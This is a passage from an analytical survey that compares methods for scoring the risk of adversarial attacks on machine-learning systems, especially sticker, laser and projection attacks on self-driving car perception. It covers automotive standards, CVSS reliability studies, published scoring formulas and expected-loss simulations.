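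It isn't clear how these methods would handle the sticker. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) defines a physical attack as one in which the attacker touches or manipulates the vulnerable system, but the person with the sticker touches the sign and never goes near the car. The risk value is 2 if the engineers still call the attack physical, and 4 if they decide that standing at the roadside is more like being on an adjacent network. Neither choice is obviously right, because the categories were made for computers.

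### Criticism from inside the industry

Attack potential avoids the built-in limit, but it depends heavily on judgement. Breier and Hou review the industry's own criticism of the method in their guide to hardware attacks. Greiner and colleagues report that the method produces inconsistent and often unrealistic results. They single out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts interpret very differently. Kamtam and colleagues found that this factor does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones.

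The stop sign shows how such a disagreement can arise. One analyst may take the window to mean access to the sign, which anyone can walk up to, and so rate it "unlimited" and get a risk value of 5. Another may take it to mean the few seconds in which an approaching car has the sign in view at the right angle, and so rate it "difficult" and get a risk value of 3.

Breier and Hou's example is an electromagnetic pulse that makes a control unit accept software it should reject. They rate it for someone who repeats a known attack. If that person owns the car, the total is 11 and feasibility is high. For a workshop employee the total is 15, or medium, and for a stranger who must remove and replace the unit unnoticed it is 21, or low. For the first person to develop the attack, even with unlimited access, it is 27, or very low. The same attack on the same unit can therefore get any of the four feasibility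 ratings. If the impact is major, its risk value ranges from 1 to 4.

Raters can also disagree about attacks with several steps. Suppose an attack has two necessary steps, and each takes an expert up to a month. Each step scores 10 points, 4 for time and 6 for expertise. Unger and colleagues add the points within each factor, up to that factor's maximum. Time comes to 8 and expertise is capped at 8, so the total is 16, or medium feasibility. Yang and colleagues take the highest score in each factor, which gives 10, or high feasibility. For a severe impact, the risk value would be 4 with the first method and 5 with the second, even though both teams follow the same standard and agree about every step. Adding seems right for time but wrong for expertise, since one expert can do both steps.

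### Proposed repairs

Greiner and colleagues propose modified scales, and Kamtam and colleagues replace expert judgement of the window with a simulation. Breier and Hou keep the scales and the matrix but restrict how analysts choose the levels. They want a team to declare in advance which attackers it is considering, such as the owner, a workshop, a stranger, or someone who buys a spare unit and studies it at leisure. Each type of attacker has a fixed window, and the team uses the widest one among the attackers who could cause the damage. They also rate an attack by the effort needed to copy it, unless evidence shows that each copy takes as much effort as the original.

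The other main rule is that a component gets no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does. In one example, a security module holds secret keys that an attacker might recover by measuring power consumption. The supplier has a summary of an evaluation that covers this module in this configuration, so the attack gets 27 points and a risk value of 2. Without the summary, the attack would get 8 points and a risk value of 5. A statement that the module contains countermeasures wouldn't be enough.

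This rule makes comparisons between suppliers much fairer, because a confident supplier can no longer get a better rating than a careful one just by assuming more. In the sticker example, a manufacturer would be unable to claim that its recogniser resists altered signs until somebody had tested it. But Breier and Hou wrote their rules for attacks on hardware, and they say that feasibility needs to be interpreted separately for attacks that deceive a sensor. They also haven't measured whether analysts who follow the rules agree more often.

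Yang and colleagues use a language model to give the rating, after it looks up similar past attacks and their scores. They used the system in four automotive projects, where penetration tests confirmed 11 of the attack paths it found. The tests are good evidence that those paths were real, but much weaker evidence that the ratings were right, since a path can work and still be harder or easier to exploit than it was rated.

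### What tests of CVSS found

CVSS is a useful comparison because researchers have tested both its formula and its users. It combines ease of exploitation and impact into a score from 0 to 10, with grades from "none" to "critical". It isn't meant to do everything a TARA does. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, CVSS is not a measure of risk. FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, lists threats to life among the factors users have to consider separately.

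Version 3 turns levels such as "low" and "high" into numbers and combines them in a complicated formula that raises one term to the 15th power. Critics objected that nobody had justified either the numbers or the formula. Mell, Spring and colleagues tested the formula for NIST in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022). They had 12 of the system's maintainers compare 66 combinations of levels that account for 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US database. They used a voting procedure to merge the answers into one ranking by severity, then looked for scores that fit this ranking and were as close as possible to the formula's. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, and they gave the same grade in 65 of the 66 cases.

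That is a good result, but the test was generous. Many sets of scores would fit the experts' order, and Mell and colleagues deliberately compared the formula with the closest set they could find. They showed that the formula ranks vulnerabilities much as its maintainers do, not that an 8 is twice as bad as a 4. They accept the critics' point that the arithmetic is invalid in most cases, and defend it only for ranking.

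The test also began with levels that somebody had already chosen. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) studied how people choose them. They asked 196 CVSS users to rate common vulnerabilities from written descriptions. One factor, called Scope, records whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. About 60% said no and 40% said yes, and the split was nearly the same for every vulnerability on which the researchers tested this factor.

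Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed their grade for at least one. Each person had two chances to change, so that figure slightly overstates the problem. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) were different, which is still a lot for people rating the same description with the same scale. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of the participants had never read it.

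The two studies are consistent, because a formula can reproduce expert opinion closely and still give unreliable scores if raters disagree about the levels. The same must be true of a TARA. Its matrix always returns the same value for the same pair of ratings, so two teams that use the same matrix can get different values only if their ratings differ. Engineers are unlikely to agree more readily about attacks such as stickers on road signs than CVSS users do about flaws in ordinary software, which they see every week.

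Version 4 of CVSS, released in November 2023, replaced the scoring formula with a lookup table. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of levels into 270 sets and had experts compare the sets. The table is based on their ranking, with small adjustments inside each set. Version 4 also dropped the troublesome Scope factor. Users now rate the impact on the vulnerable system and on other systems separately, and the latter can include human safety. The studies by Mell and Wunder both concern version 3, so they don't show whether people agree more about the new factors.

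CVSS still requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the vector string, a line of abbreviations that lists the level chosen for each factor. The sticker's risk value of 4 could come with a similar line: up to one month, expert, restricted knowledge, easy access, standard equipment, severe impact. A reader who thinks access to a roadside sign is unlimited could then change that entry and see the value become 5.

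## Single scores for published attacks on machine learning

Several research groups have applied combined scores to published attacks. Some scored the same attacks, so their results can be compared.

### The University of California score

Laser attacks on vehicle sensors had a high success rate in published tests, but few people are likely to use them because the equipment costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone in the street. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, give this example to show that an attack's success rate does not measure its risk. They define the "daily-life risk" of an attack as the likelihood that somebody will use it in real life.

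Their study covers 56 papers from 2017 to 2023, all on physical attacks against the perception of autonomous vehicles. They sorted the attacks into eight types and listed seven factors that might affect an attacker's choice: knowledge, effectiveness, robustness to changing conditions, deployability, stealthiness, cost, and the level at which researchers had tested the attack. Their first calculation uses only deployability (*D*), stealthiness (*S*) and cost (*C*):

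*Risk(A) = P(A | D) · P(A | S) · P(A | C)*

Here *P(A | D)* is the likelihood that an attacker uses attack *A*, given how easy it is to deploy, and the other two terms are defined the same way. Chakraborty and Chen graded each factor high, medium or low. The grade that is best for the attacker counts as 1, medium as 2/3, and the grade that is worst for the attacker as 1/3. The last column below shows the result when medium counts as 1/2 instead.

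| Type of attack | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Published score | Score if medium is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | High | High | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | High | Medium | Low | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | Medium | Medium | Low | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3D object | High | High | High | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Low | Low | Medium | 0.07 | 0.06 |
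| Projected light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sound | Low | Low | High | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Chakraborty and Chen conclude that the top three types deserve the most attention from engineers and policymakers. If medium is scored as 1/2, the grades stay in the same order, but camouflage falls below 3D objects and out of the top three.

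Camouflage and 3D objects swap places depending on the value given to medium. Camouflage has two medium grades, so its score is the square of that value. A 3D object has one unfavourable grade, so its score is the value for that grade, 1/3. Camouflage therefore ranks higher only if medium is worth more than about 0.58. As long as all three factors share the same values, the value for medium doesn't change the order of any other pair in the table, and printed images always come first and patches second.

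The grades are also debatable. The study grades camouflage as low-cost even though it has to cover a whole vehicle. With a medium cost grade, camouflage would score 0.30, again below 3D objects. If 3D printing became cheap enough for a medium grade, 3D objects would score 0.67 and tie with patches.

### What the score leaves out

The score does not measure damage. A poster of a pedestrian may make a car brake when nobody is there, while a patch may stop a car from detecting a real pedestrian. The second error is probably worse, but the formula does not account for this. In effect, the score is a likelihood based on several kinds of attacker effort and the chance of being seen. Calculating risk in the usual sense would also require an estimate of the damage.

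The score also leaves out whether the attack works. The laser example shows that a high success rate isn't enough to make an attack likely, but an attack that rarely works is also unlikely. Chakraborty and Chen explain that models that rely only on cameras have trouble telling a flat picture from a solid object. A printed pedestrian might have no effect on a car that also measures distance with lasers, yet it would still score 1. They plan to add effectiveness and the other three missing factors later.

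Chakraborty and Chen justify multiplying the factors by saying that each affects the likelihood independently, but independence alone doesn't make the formula correct. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible attacks, half are cheap, half are easy to deploy and half are stealthy. These properties are independent, so 125 attacks have all three. Attackers use 100 of the 1,000, all of them among those 125.

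Of the 500 cheap attacks, attackers use 100, or 20%. The figure is also 20% for the stealthy attacks and for the easily deployed ones. The product rule therefore gives an attack with all three properties a likelihood of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The real figure is 100 out of 125, or 80%. If the properties are independent both among all attacks and among those in use, the correct formula is

*P(A | D, S, C) = P(A | D) · P(A | S) · P(A | C) / P(A)²*

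where *P(A)* is the likelihood before anything is known about the three factors, 10% in this example. Leaving out the division does no harm to a ranking if *P(A)* is the same for every type of attack, but nobody has shown that it is.

The product rule makes sense if each number is the share of attackers not deterred by one obstacle. If two-thirds would risk being seen and one-third would pay the cost, two-ninths would do both, provided the obstacles deter people independently. But the factors here overlap. Deployability includes the materials and expertise an attack needs, and cost includes the tools and personnel, so someone with a well-equipped laboratory gets past both obstacles.

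The published numbers are also too high to be literal probabilities. The score of 1 for printed images would mean that an attacker is certain to use one. If each attacker chose one of the eight types, the scores would add up to 1, but they add up to 2.63. Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and plan a user study, which they say is needed to find the real ones. It isn't clear whom they should survey, because people who intend to attack cars are unlikely to take part.

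### An earlier score based on expert comparisons

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier score with more carefully chosen weights. The score was intended as an equivalent of CVSS for attacks on the machine-learning systems that companies run. To set the weights, eight experts compared the attributes of attacks in pairs. For example, they judged whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain a substitute dataset or to manipulate what a sensor captures, and by how much.

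The analytic hierarchy process turns such comparisons into weights and checks each expert's answers for contradictions, such as rating A harder than B, B harder than C, and C harder than A. Experts whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them. Agreement between the experts was strong, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This doesn't show that they were right, since nobody compared their weights with attacks that had happened.

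The experts gave the most weight to the access and knowledge an attacker needs, and less to impact and success rate. Black-box evasion attacks scored among the most severe because they require little access or knowledge. Poisoning attacks scored low despite their impact because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

Bitton and colleagues then added attacks on machine learning to MulVAL, an open-source tool that draws attack graphs. An attack graph shows every route to an attacker's goal and what each step requires. The risk of a route is its impact times the likelihood that the attacker gets to the end. Their worked example is a company network with two routes to a wrong output:

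| Route | Likelihood of each step | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model and craft an evasion attack | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Break into the web server, then the database, then poison the training data | 0.71, 0.61, 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The second route does twice the damage on their scale but has half the risk, because the attacker has to complete three steps. Multiplication is easier to justify here than in the University of California score because the factors are successive steps that all have to succeed. Their probabilities can be multiplied if each one is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded.

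The probabilities have a weaker basis. The values 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35 come from an old version of CVSS, where they stand for low, medium and high complexity in ordinary software flaws. Bitton and colleagues reuse them for how well an attack on a model performs. Their worked example sensibly assigns 0.35 to low performance, but their printed equation assigns 0.71 to low performance and 0.35 to high performance. Under the printed equation, the poisoning route would have a risk of 0.203 and the evasion route 0.201, so the company would fix them in the opposite order.

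### How FRAME calculates a score

Asaf Shabtai, who worked on the 2021 score, is also one of the three researchers behind *FRAME*. This framework adds something that both earlier scores lack, a collection of success rates from published experiments. It calculates a risk score in four stages:

1. **Feasibility.** The people who run a system fill in a questionnaire about it with a particular attacker in mind. The framework converts each answer to a number from 0 to 1, then multiplies the numbers for everything an attack requires. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks, takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the easiest attack gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.
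2. **Success rate.** The framework looks up published attacks on similar systems and averages their success rates. If it finds no exact match, it uses less similar systems and gives them less weight.
3. **Likelihood.** For each mode, digital or physical, likelihood is feasibility times success rate. The overall likelihood is *L = 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical)*.
4. **Risk.** The final score is *10 · L · I*, up to a maximum of 10, where *I* is the impact according to the questionnaire.

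For example, if an attack has a likelihood of 0.5 in digital form and 0.2 in physical form, its overall likelihood is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. With an impact of 0.9, it scores 5.4.

This design addresses two objections to the University of California score by including both damage and success. It also gives different results for different attackers, such as an employee and a customer. But its success rates are only as reliable as the records behind them, which a language model extracted from papers. When the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8.

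The rescaling in the first stage makes scores depend on the other attacks in the list. Suppose three attacks have feasibilities of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which become 1, 0.5 and 0 after rescaling. Adding a much harder attack, with a feasibility of 0.0001, changes the rescaled values of the first three to 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Two of them now look more feasible, although nothing about them has changed. This makes it risky to compare a score of 6 for one system with a score of 6 for another.

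Two of the published formulas also look wrong. The impact formula subtracts the severity of each kind of harm from 1 and multiplies the results. Severities of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the product gets smaller as the harm gets worse. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so the intended formula was probably 1 minus this product, which gives 0.9 in this example.

The other formula updates the score after adversarial retraining, a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks. It multiplies the old score by the attack's remaining success rate, so an attack with a score of 6.0 and a remaining success rate of 30% drops to 1.8. But the old score already includes a success rate. If that rate was 60%, the defence has halved it, and the score should fall only to about 3.

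### How the researchers evaluated FRAME

Shapira and colleagues tested the framework on six systems, none of them a vehicle. The systems included a filter for malicious email, a model that ranks product reviews and a controller for satellite beams. Developers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire, reviewed the attacks the framework ranked highest, and said whether they agreed that these were the most serious. Three experts in adversarial machine learning then discussed each case and gave the framework an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy.

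These marks show that the rankings seemed reasonable to people who had already seen them. Asking the experts for their own rankings first and then comparing would have been a harder test. The three experts also answered as a group, so their answers don't show how far they would have agreed separately. The evaluation did not check whether high-scoring attacks were more common or did more damage in practice.

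### The same attacks under the automotive standard

In the same year as the University of California study, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rated 38 published attacks on camera systems with the automotive standard ISO/SAE 21434. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for surveys, and this is not the 2026 survey of the same name.) Some of these attacks belong to types that Chakraborty and Chen scored:

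| Published attack | Score for its type, Chakraborty and Chen (highest is 1) | Risk value, Kühr and colleagues (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | 0.67 | 2 |
| 3D-printed object | 0.33 | 1 |
| Projected images of road objects | 0.04 | 5 |
| Laser against traffic-light recognition | 0.04 | 4 |
| Sound against a camera's stabiliser | 0.04 | 1 |

The two schemes agree that the sound attack is a low risk, but otherwise they come close to reversing each other's order. The points behind two of the risk values show why:

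| Factor | Stickers on a stop sign | Projected images |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | White-box (11) | Black-box (0) |
| Expertise | Multiple experts (8) | Expert (6) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Specialised (4) |
| Window of opportunity | Within 10 metres (1) | Within 100 metres (0) |
| Total | 20 | 10 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |
| Impact | Major | Severe |
| Risk value | 2 | 5 |

Knowledge makes the biggest difference. The stickers get 11 points because the researchers who designed them had full access to the model. Chakraborty and Chen list knowledge as a factor but don't score it yet. They score stealthiness, which counts heavily against a projector in the street. The automotive standard has no separate factor for stealthiness. Impact also makes a difference, because Kühr and colleagues include it and Chakraborty and Chen don't.

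The 11 points are hard to justify as a measure of what a real attacker needs, since a substitute model or a published design might be enough. If the stickers needed no inside knowledge, their total would be 9, their feasibility would be high and their risk value would rise from 2 to 4. Rating an attack by the conditions of the original experiment can therefore make it look safer because the researchers assumed inside knowledge that a real attacker might not need.

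Kühr and colleagues also changed the standard's method in two ways. They left out elapsed time, because they felt it didn't suit attacks that exploit the properties of hardware, but kept the thresholds for the feasibility ratings. As a result, an attack that takes months to develop can look much easier than it would under the full method. They also replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which researchers had demonstrated the attack. An attack that works from 50 metres gets no points for difficulty of access, even if the attacker would have to stand on a motorway.

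Part of the disagreement about lasers comes from the categories. Chakraborty and Chen score all laser and infrared attacks together and rate their cost as high. In a small test, Kühr and colleagues pointed an ordinary laser rangefinder at a hobbyist camera, and an object detector failed to find a stop sign ten metres away. The detector found the sign again when they switched on a camera mode that handles strong contrasts better. One test on a cheap camera is little evidence about cars, but it shows that some laser attacks don't need a $10,000 rig, a difference that a single score for the whole category hides.

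### Stickers and poisoned data in newer assessments

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) assigns a high risk to an attack in which a sticker on a vehicle makes another car's perception network detect an empty road. It rates the impact as high because the cars could crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. It uses the same automotive standard as Kühr and colleagues but assigns the levels directly instead of adding up points, so the attacker's knowledge of the model doesn't lower the rating.

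The two scenarios differ, since hiding a car may well be more dangerous than changing a sign, but much of the gap seems to come from the method. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they set the levels by their own judgement and didn't use incident data or ask several experts.

They also assess accidental failures with the procedure in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. It rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the accident. They give manipulated inputs the worst rating for the last factor, because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on. None of the other schemes here has a separate factor for the driver's ability to prevent an accident, although an attentive driver might make an otherwise deadly sticker fairly harmless.

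Even a single scheme can give very different scores to much the same attack. In *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025) scored 42 threats by averaging five factors: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. "Adversarial visual input" got 3.8, the joint highest score, while "Tampering with the environment", which includes printed images, got 2.8. The largest differences were in exploitability and affected users, on both of which the first threat got 4 and the second got 1. The difference in affected users could come from counting every car that passes a sign in one case and only one car in the other. This is weaker evidence than the other studies because some of the printed averages don't match the factor grades. For instance, one threat with grades of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 has a printed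 score of 2.6, but those grades average 3.2.

The schemes also disagree about poisoning. The eight experts in the 2021 study ranked it near the bottom because the attacker needs write access to the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues call it a high risk because they think manipulated images are easy to slip into a dataset. Both groups could be right about the systems they had in mind. In the 2021 example, the training data sat behind two firewalls, and the attacker had to break into a web server and a database to reach it. In the 2026 scenario, the attacker uploads the images. A manufacturer that wants to use either rating must first find out who can add images to its training data.

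## Expected damage as a probability or a sum of money

The scoring schemes disagree about stickers and poisoned data partly because each one picks its own numbers for "low", "medium" and "high". Probabilities and sums of money don't need such a choice, because both are on ratio scales and an assessor may multiply one by the other. For a single kind of attack, the expected loss per year is

*L = λ · p · C*

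where *λ* is the number of attempts per year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *C* is the average damage when it does. With one attempt every two years, a success chance of 0.3 and damage of €2 million, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × €2 million, or €300,000 a year.

This formula accounts for effort without a separate scale, so nobody has to decide how many hours of work are equivalent to one laser. An attack that takes six months in a laboratory has a low *λ*, because few people will try it, and perhaps a low *p*, because some of them will fail. A manufacturer can also add up the expected losses from 50 minor attacks and compare the total with the price of a countermeasure. Risk values can't be added this way, because no number of attacks rated 2 is equivalent to one rated 5.

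The expected-damage calculation depends on estimating the three quantities properly. Machine-learning researchers can say the most about *p* because they can measure it in a laboratory.

### The probability that an attack does damage unnoticed

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, define the risk of operating a model *M* as

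*risk(M) = P_dam(M) · C_dam*.

They treat the cost *C_dam* as the same for every model and concentrate on the probability. Damage occurs when an attacker alters an input, the model's prediction changes, and nobody notices the manipulation. Their running example is a filter that stops people from uploading copyrighted pictures. If a moderator spots the doctored picture, the attack has failed even though it fooled the filter. Therefore

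*P_dam = P(success) · P(unnoticed, given success)*.

Suppose the attacks fool the filter on 150 of 200 pictures, and moderators miss 90 of those 150. The probability of damage is then 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

A tester can't estimate this by adding random noise to pictures, because a real attacker searches for changes that work. The tester has to imitate that search for every picture in the sample:

1. Run every attack that the expected attacker could use.
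2. From the changes that fool the model, keep the smallest. The attacker can't ask the moderator in advance and so assumes that smaller changes are safer.
3. Show the result to the moderator, and count it if the moderator misses it.

The estimate is the count divided by the number of pictures. Effort matters in the first step, because an attacker who can't see inside the model or has little computing power has fewer attacks to choose from. Klemenc and Trittenbach leave open how an attacker on a limited budget would choose among them.

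Human inspection is slow, and the moderators would have to start again with every new model. To avoid this, Klemenc and Trittenbach assume that the chance of going unnoticed depends only on the size of the change. A company can then question people once for each application, fit a curve *Ψ* to their answers, and reuse it for every model in that application. They sketch such a fit from 30 examples. The estimate becomes

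*P̂_dam = (1/n) · Σ Ψ(dᵢ)*

where *n* is the number of pictures and *dᵢ* is the smallest change that fooled the model on picture *i*. A picture on which every attack failed adds nothing to the sum.

In an example with five pictures, the attacks fool the model on four, with changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps, and fail on the fifth. If people miss changes of those sizes with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the estimate is 2.65/5 = 0.53. A conventional attack success rate instead treats every change up to a fixed limit as invisible and every larger one as certain to be caught. The rate is 3/5 = 0.6 with a limit of 8 steps and 1/5 = 0.2 with a limit of 2 steps.

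### What "unbiased" and "consistent" mean here

Klemenc and Trittenbach prove that their estimator is unbiased, which means that if many testers each drew their own sample of pictures, their estimates would average out to the true probability. They also prove that it is consistent, which means that one tester's estimate approaches the true probability as the sample grows.

Some robustness metrics behave less well. For example, some researchers report the smallest change that fools a model on any picture in the sample. That figure can fall but not rise as testers add pictures, and in the experiments it fell towards zero for every model.

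Both proofs, however, cover only the sampling of pictures. The "true" probability is specific to the chosen attacks and curve. If real attackers have a better attack, or if people notice less than the curve implies, a larger sample brings the estimate closer to the wrong number.

### Choosing between four models

Since *C_dam* is the same for all models, the operator picks the model with the lowest probability of damage. Klemenc and Trittenbach tried this on four public image classifiers, three of them trained with methods meant to make them robust. They used 200 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attacker had three search algorithms with eight settings each. The success rates below are for attacks that could change brightness by at most 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The last column is on a scale of 0 to 1.

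| Model | Success rate, limit 2 | Success rate, limit 8 | Estimated P_dam | Smallest change that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon-Semi | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00095 |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.00119 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.00020 |
| Baseline | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.00018 |

The conventional metrics contradict each other. With a limit of 2 steps, Engstrom-Robust looks safer than Rice-Overfit, but with a limit of 8 it looks less safe. Rice-Overfit ranks first of the four models when they are compared by the smallest change that worked, while Carmon-Semi ranks first on the new estimate. Klemenc and Trittenbach conclude that neither conventional metric is reliable for choosing a model. That seems too strong for the success rates, since an operator using them would have chosen Carmon-Semi at either limit. The rankings at the two limits differ only in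 second place, and the new estimates for the two models competing for it differ by 0.01, which is probably too little to mean much on 200 pictures.

The experiment also involved no human detector. Klemenc and Trittenbach built the curve from the four models themselves, by setting the chance that a change goes unnoticed to the share of all picture-and-model pairs that needed a larger change. The Baseline's 0.76 therefore means that a picture drawn at random from the pool of all four models has a 76% chance of having needed a larger change than a random picture attacked on the Baseline.

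Scores of this kind must average about 0.5 when the attacks eventually succeed on every picture, as they did here. The four published scores average 0.49. Four equally robust models would each score about 0.5, whether that robustness was high or low. Removing the Baseline would raise the average of the other three from 0.40 to about 0.5, even though those models had not changed. Klemenc and Trittenbach offer this version only as a relative comparison, which is the right way to read it, because multiplying 0.33 by €2 million would not give an expected loss.

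With a properly measured curve, the estimate would be a real probability, but it would suit an upload filter better than a road-sign classifier. A driver may see a large sticker and take it for graffiti, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether people react to it. The constant cost also means that misreading a stop sign as "give way" counts the same as misreading it as "speed limit 80". The estimate assumes an attempted attack, so it doesn't account for how often attempts will happen.

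### Annual loss expectancy and Monte Carlo simulation

Corporate security teams have long used annual loss expectancy, which is the expected number of loss events per year times the average loss per event. An organisation that expects a €500,000 loss once every five years has an annual loss expectancy of €100,000.

Because the inputs are uncertain, analysts often replace fixed values with ranges and run a Monte Carlo simulation. For each year, the simulation randomly draws the number of attacks, determines which ones succeed, draws a loss for each success and adds up the losses. After thousands of simulated years, the average total is the annual loss expectancy, and the list of totals shows how often high-loss years occur.

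*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to machine learning, using attack likelihoods and ranges of impact as inputs. It estimates an annual loss expectancy of about $1.6 million for a ransomware attack on an organisation's machine-learning system. The distribution has a heavy tail, so very large losses are more common than the typical year would suggest. The paper also runs the model on evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, which shows that the method can handle them, but its forecasts could only be verified by comparing them with recorded losses.

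Robustness tests can supply one of the inputs, the probability that an attack succeeds. In *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024) take this probability from curves that plot a model's accuracy against the strength of an attack. In their example, a network that reads handwritten digits is right 87% of the time under an attack of a certain strength, and about 93% of the time with any of three defences. They therefore set the probability at 0.13 without a defence and 0.07 with one, and vary it in the simulation to reflect uncertainty. With one attempt every two years and €2 million of damage per success, a defence would cut the expected loss from €130,000 to €70,000 a year, provided that attackers don't change their method in response.

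### What the mean hides

Imagine two fleets of cars. In fleet A, pranksters with stickers cause €200,000 of minor damage every year. Fleet B has no losses in a normal year, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a coordinated attack that causes €200 million of damage.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per year | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Chance of any loss in a year | 100% | 0.1% |
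| Value at risk, 99% | €200,000 | €0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | €200,000 | €20 million |
| Largest loss | €200,000 | €200 million |

The means are identical, although the loss in fleet B might bankrupt the manufacturer. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes the two measures in the middle of the table as standard ways to capture bad outcomes. Value at risk is the loss that will not be exceeded in a chosen share of years, here 99%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining years. Fleet B's value at risk does not include the catastrophe because it happens in fewer than 1% of years. Its expected shortfall does, since a tenth of the worst 1% of years cost €200 million each and the rest cost nothing.

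No single measure is reliable for every shape of loss distribution, which is a good reason to publish the full distribution. *A System to Calculate Cyber-Value-at-Risk* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2022) does this, so a reader can look up the probability of losing more than any given amount.

The number of simulated years also matters. A run of 1,000 years has a 37% chance of containing no catastrophe in fleet B, and its mean loss would then be zero. A run of 100,000 years would contain about 100 catastrophes, and its mean would usually be within about 10% of the correct value. But a longer run can't reveal that the assumed chance of a catastrophe is wrong. If the real chance is one in 100 a year rather than one in 1,000, the mean loss is €2 million, however many years are simulated.

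Someone still has to decide how much worse fleet B is. Camacho and colleagues use a utility function that penalises large losses more than proportionately:

*u = 1 − exp(ρ · l)*

Here *l* is the loss, including the cost of any defences, and a higher *ρ* means a stronger dislike of risk. If *ρ* is 1 divided by €50 million, fleet B is as bad as a guaranteed loss of about €2.6 million a year, 13 times the figure for fleet A. Halving *ρ* reduces fleet B's figure to about €640,000. The formula makes the attitude to risk explicit, but the manufacturer has to choose *ρ*.

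### Guessed rates and priced deaths

Most of the uncertainty is in *λ*, the number of attempts. This number is easier to estimate for ransomware because attacks are common enough for companies to publish statistics. *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting* (Lefler, 2026) bases the frequency of ransomware attacks on a financial firm on Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, and the size of the losses on a similar report from IBM. There is no similar report for altered road signs. Camacho and colleagues allow expert judgement where data are missing. For targeted attacks, they simulate the attacker's decision, which requires the defender to guess what the attacker wants and believes.

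Expected loss is proportional to *λ*, so it is at least as uncertain as the estimate of *λ*. If experts can only narrow the frequency of sticker attacks on a fleet to between once a year and once a century, the expected loss is uncertain by a factor of 100. Errors in a borrowed damage estimate also carry over to the expected loss. *MAGIC* (2022), which presents a method for estimating the likelihood of cyber incidents, includes a simulation that takes its minimum, most likely and maximum losses unchanged from an earlier published scenario. The loss categories range from lost productivity to fines and do not include injury or death.

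In a car, the losses that matter most are fatalities and injuries. Camacho and colleagues list these among the impacts that cannot be measured directly in money, and combine them with the other impacts by giving each a weight. The weight on fatalities implies a monetary value for a life, and that value can change which countermeasure ranks higher. Suppose one countermeasure prevents €3 million of property damage a year and another prevents one death every two years. The second is worth more only if the manufacturer values a life at over €6 million.

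Many people find it offensive to put a price on a life, but rating scales also involve weighing harm to people against money. A company that gives the same risk value to a severe financial loss and a severe injury treats them as equally urgent without naming an amount. An assessor can avoid the conversion by reporting expected deaths and expected financial loss in euros separately. Separate indicators are again difficult to weigh against each other, but there are only two, and both have real units.

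### Whether anyone has checked the numbers

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, Verendel (2009) reviewed 90 papers from 1981 to 2008 that tried to express security in numbers, and sorted them by what they measured, what they assumed and how they tested their results. He found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear", because hardly anyone had compared them with data from systems in use. Many of the assumptions came from other fields, such as reliability theory, and had little support in security.

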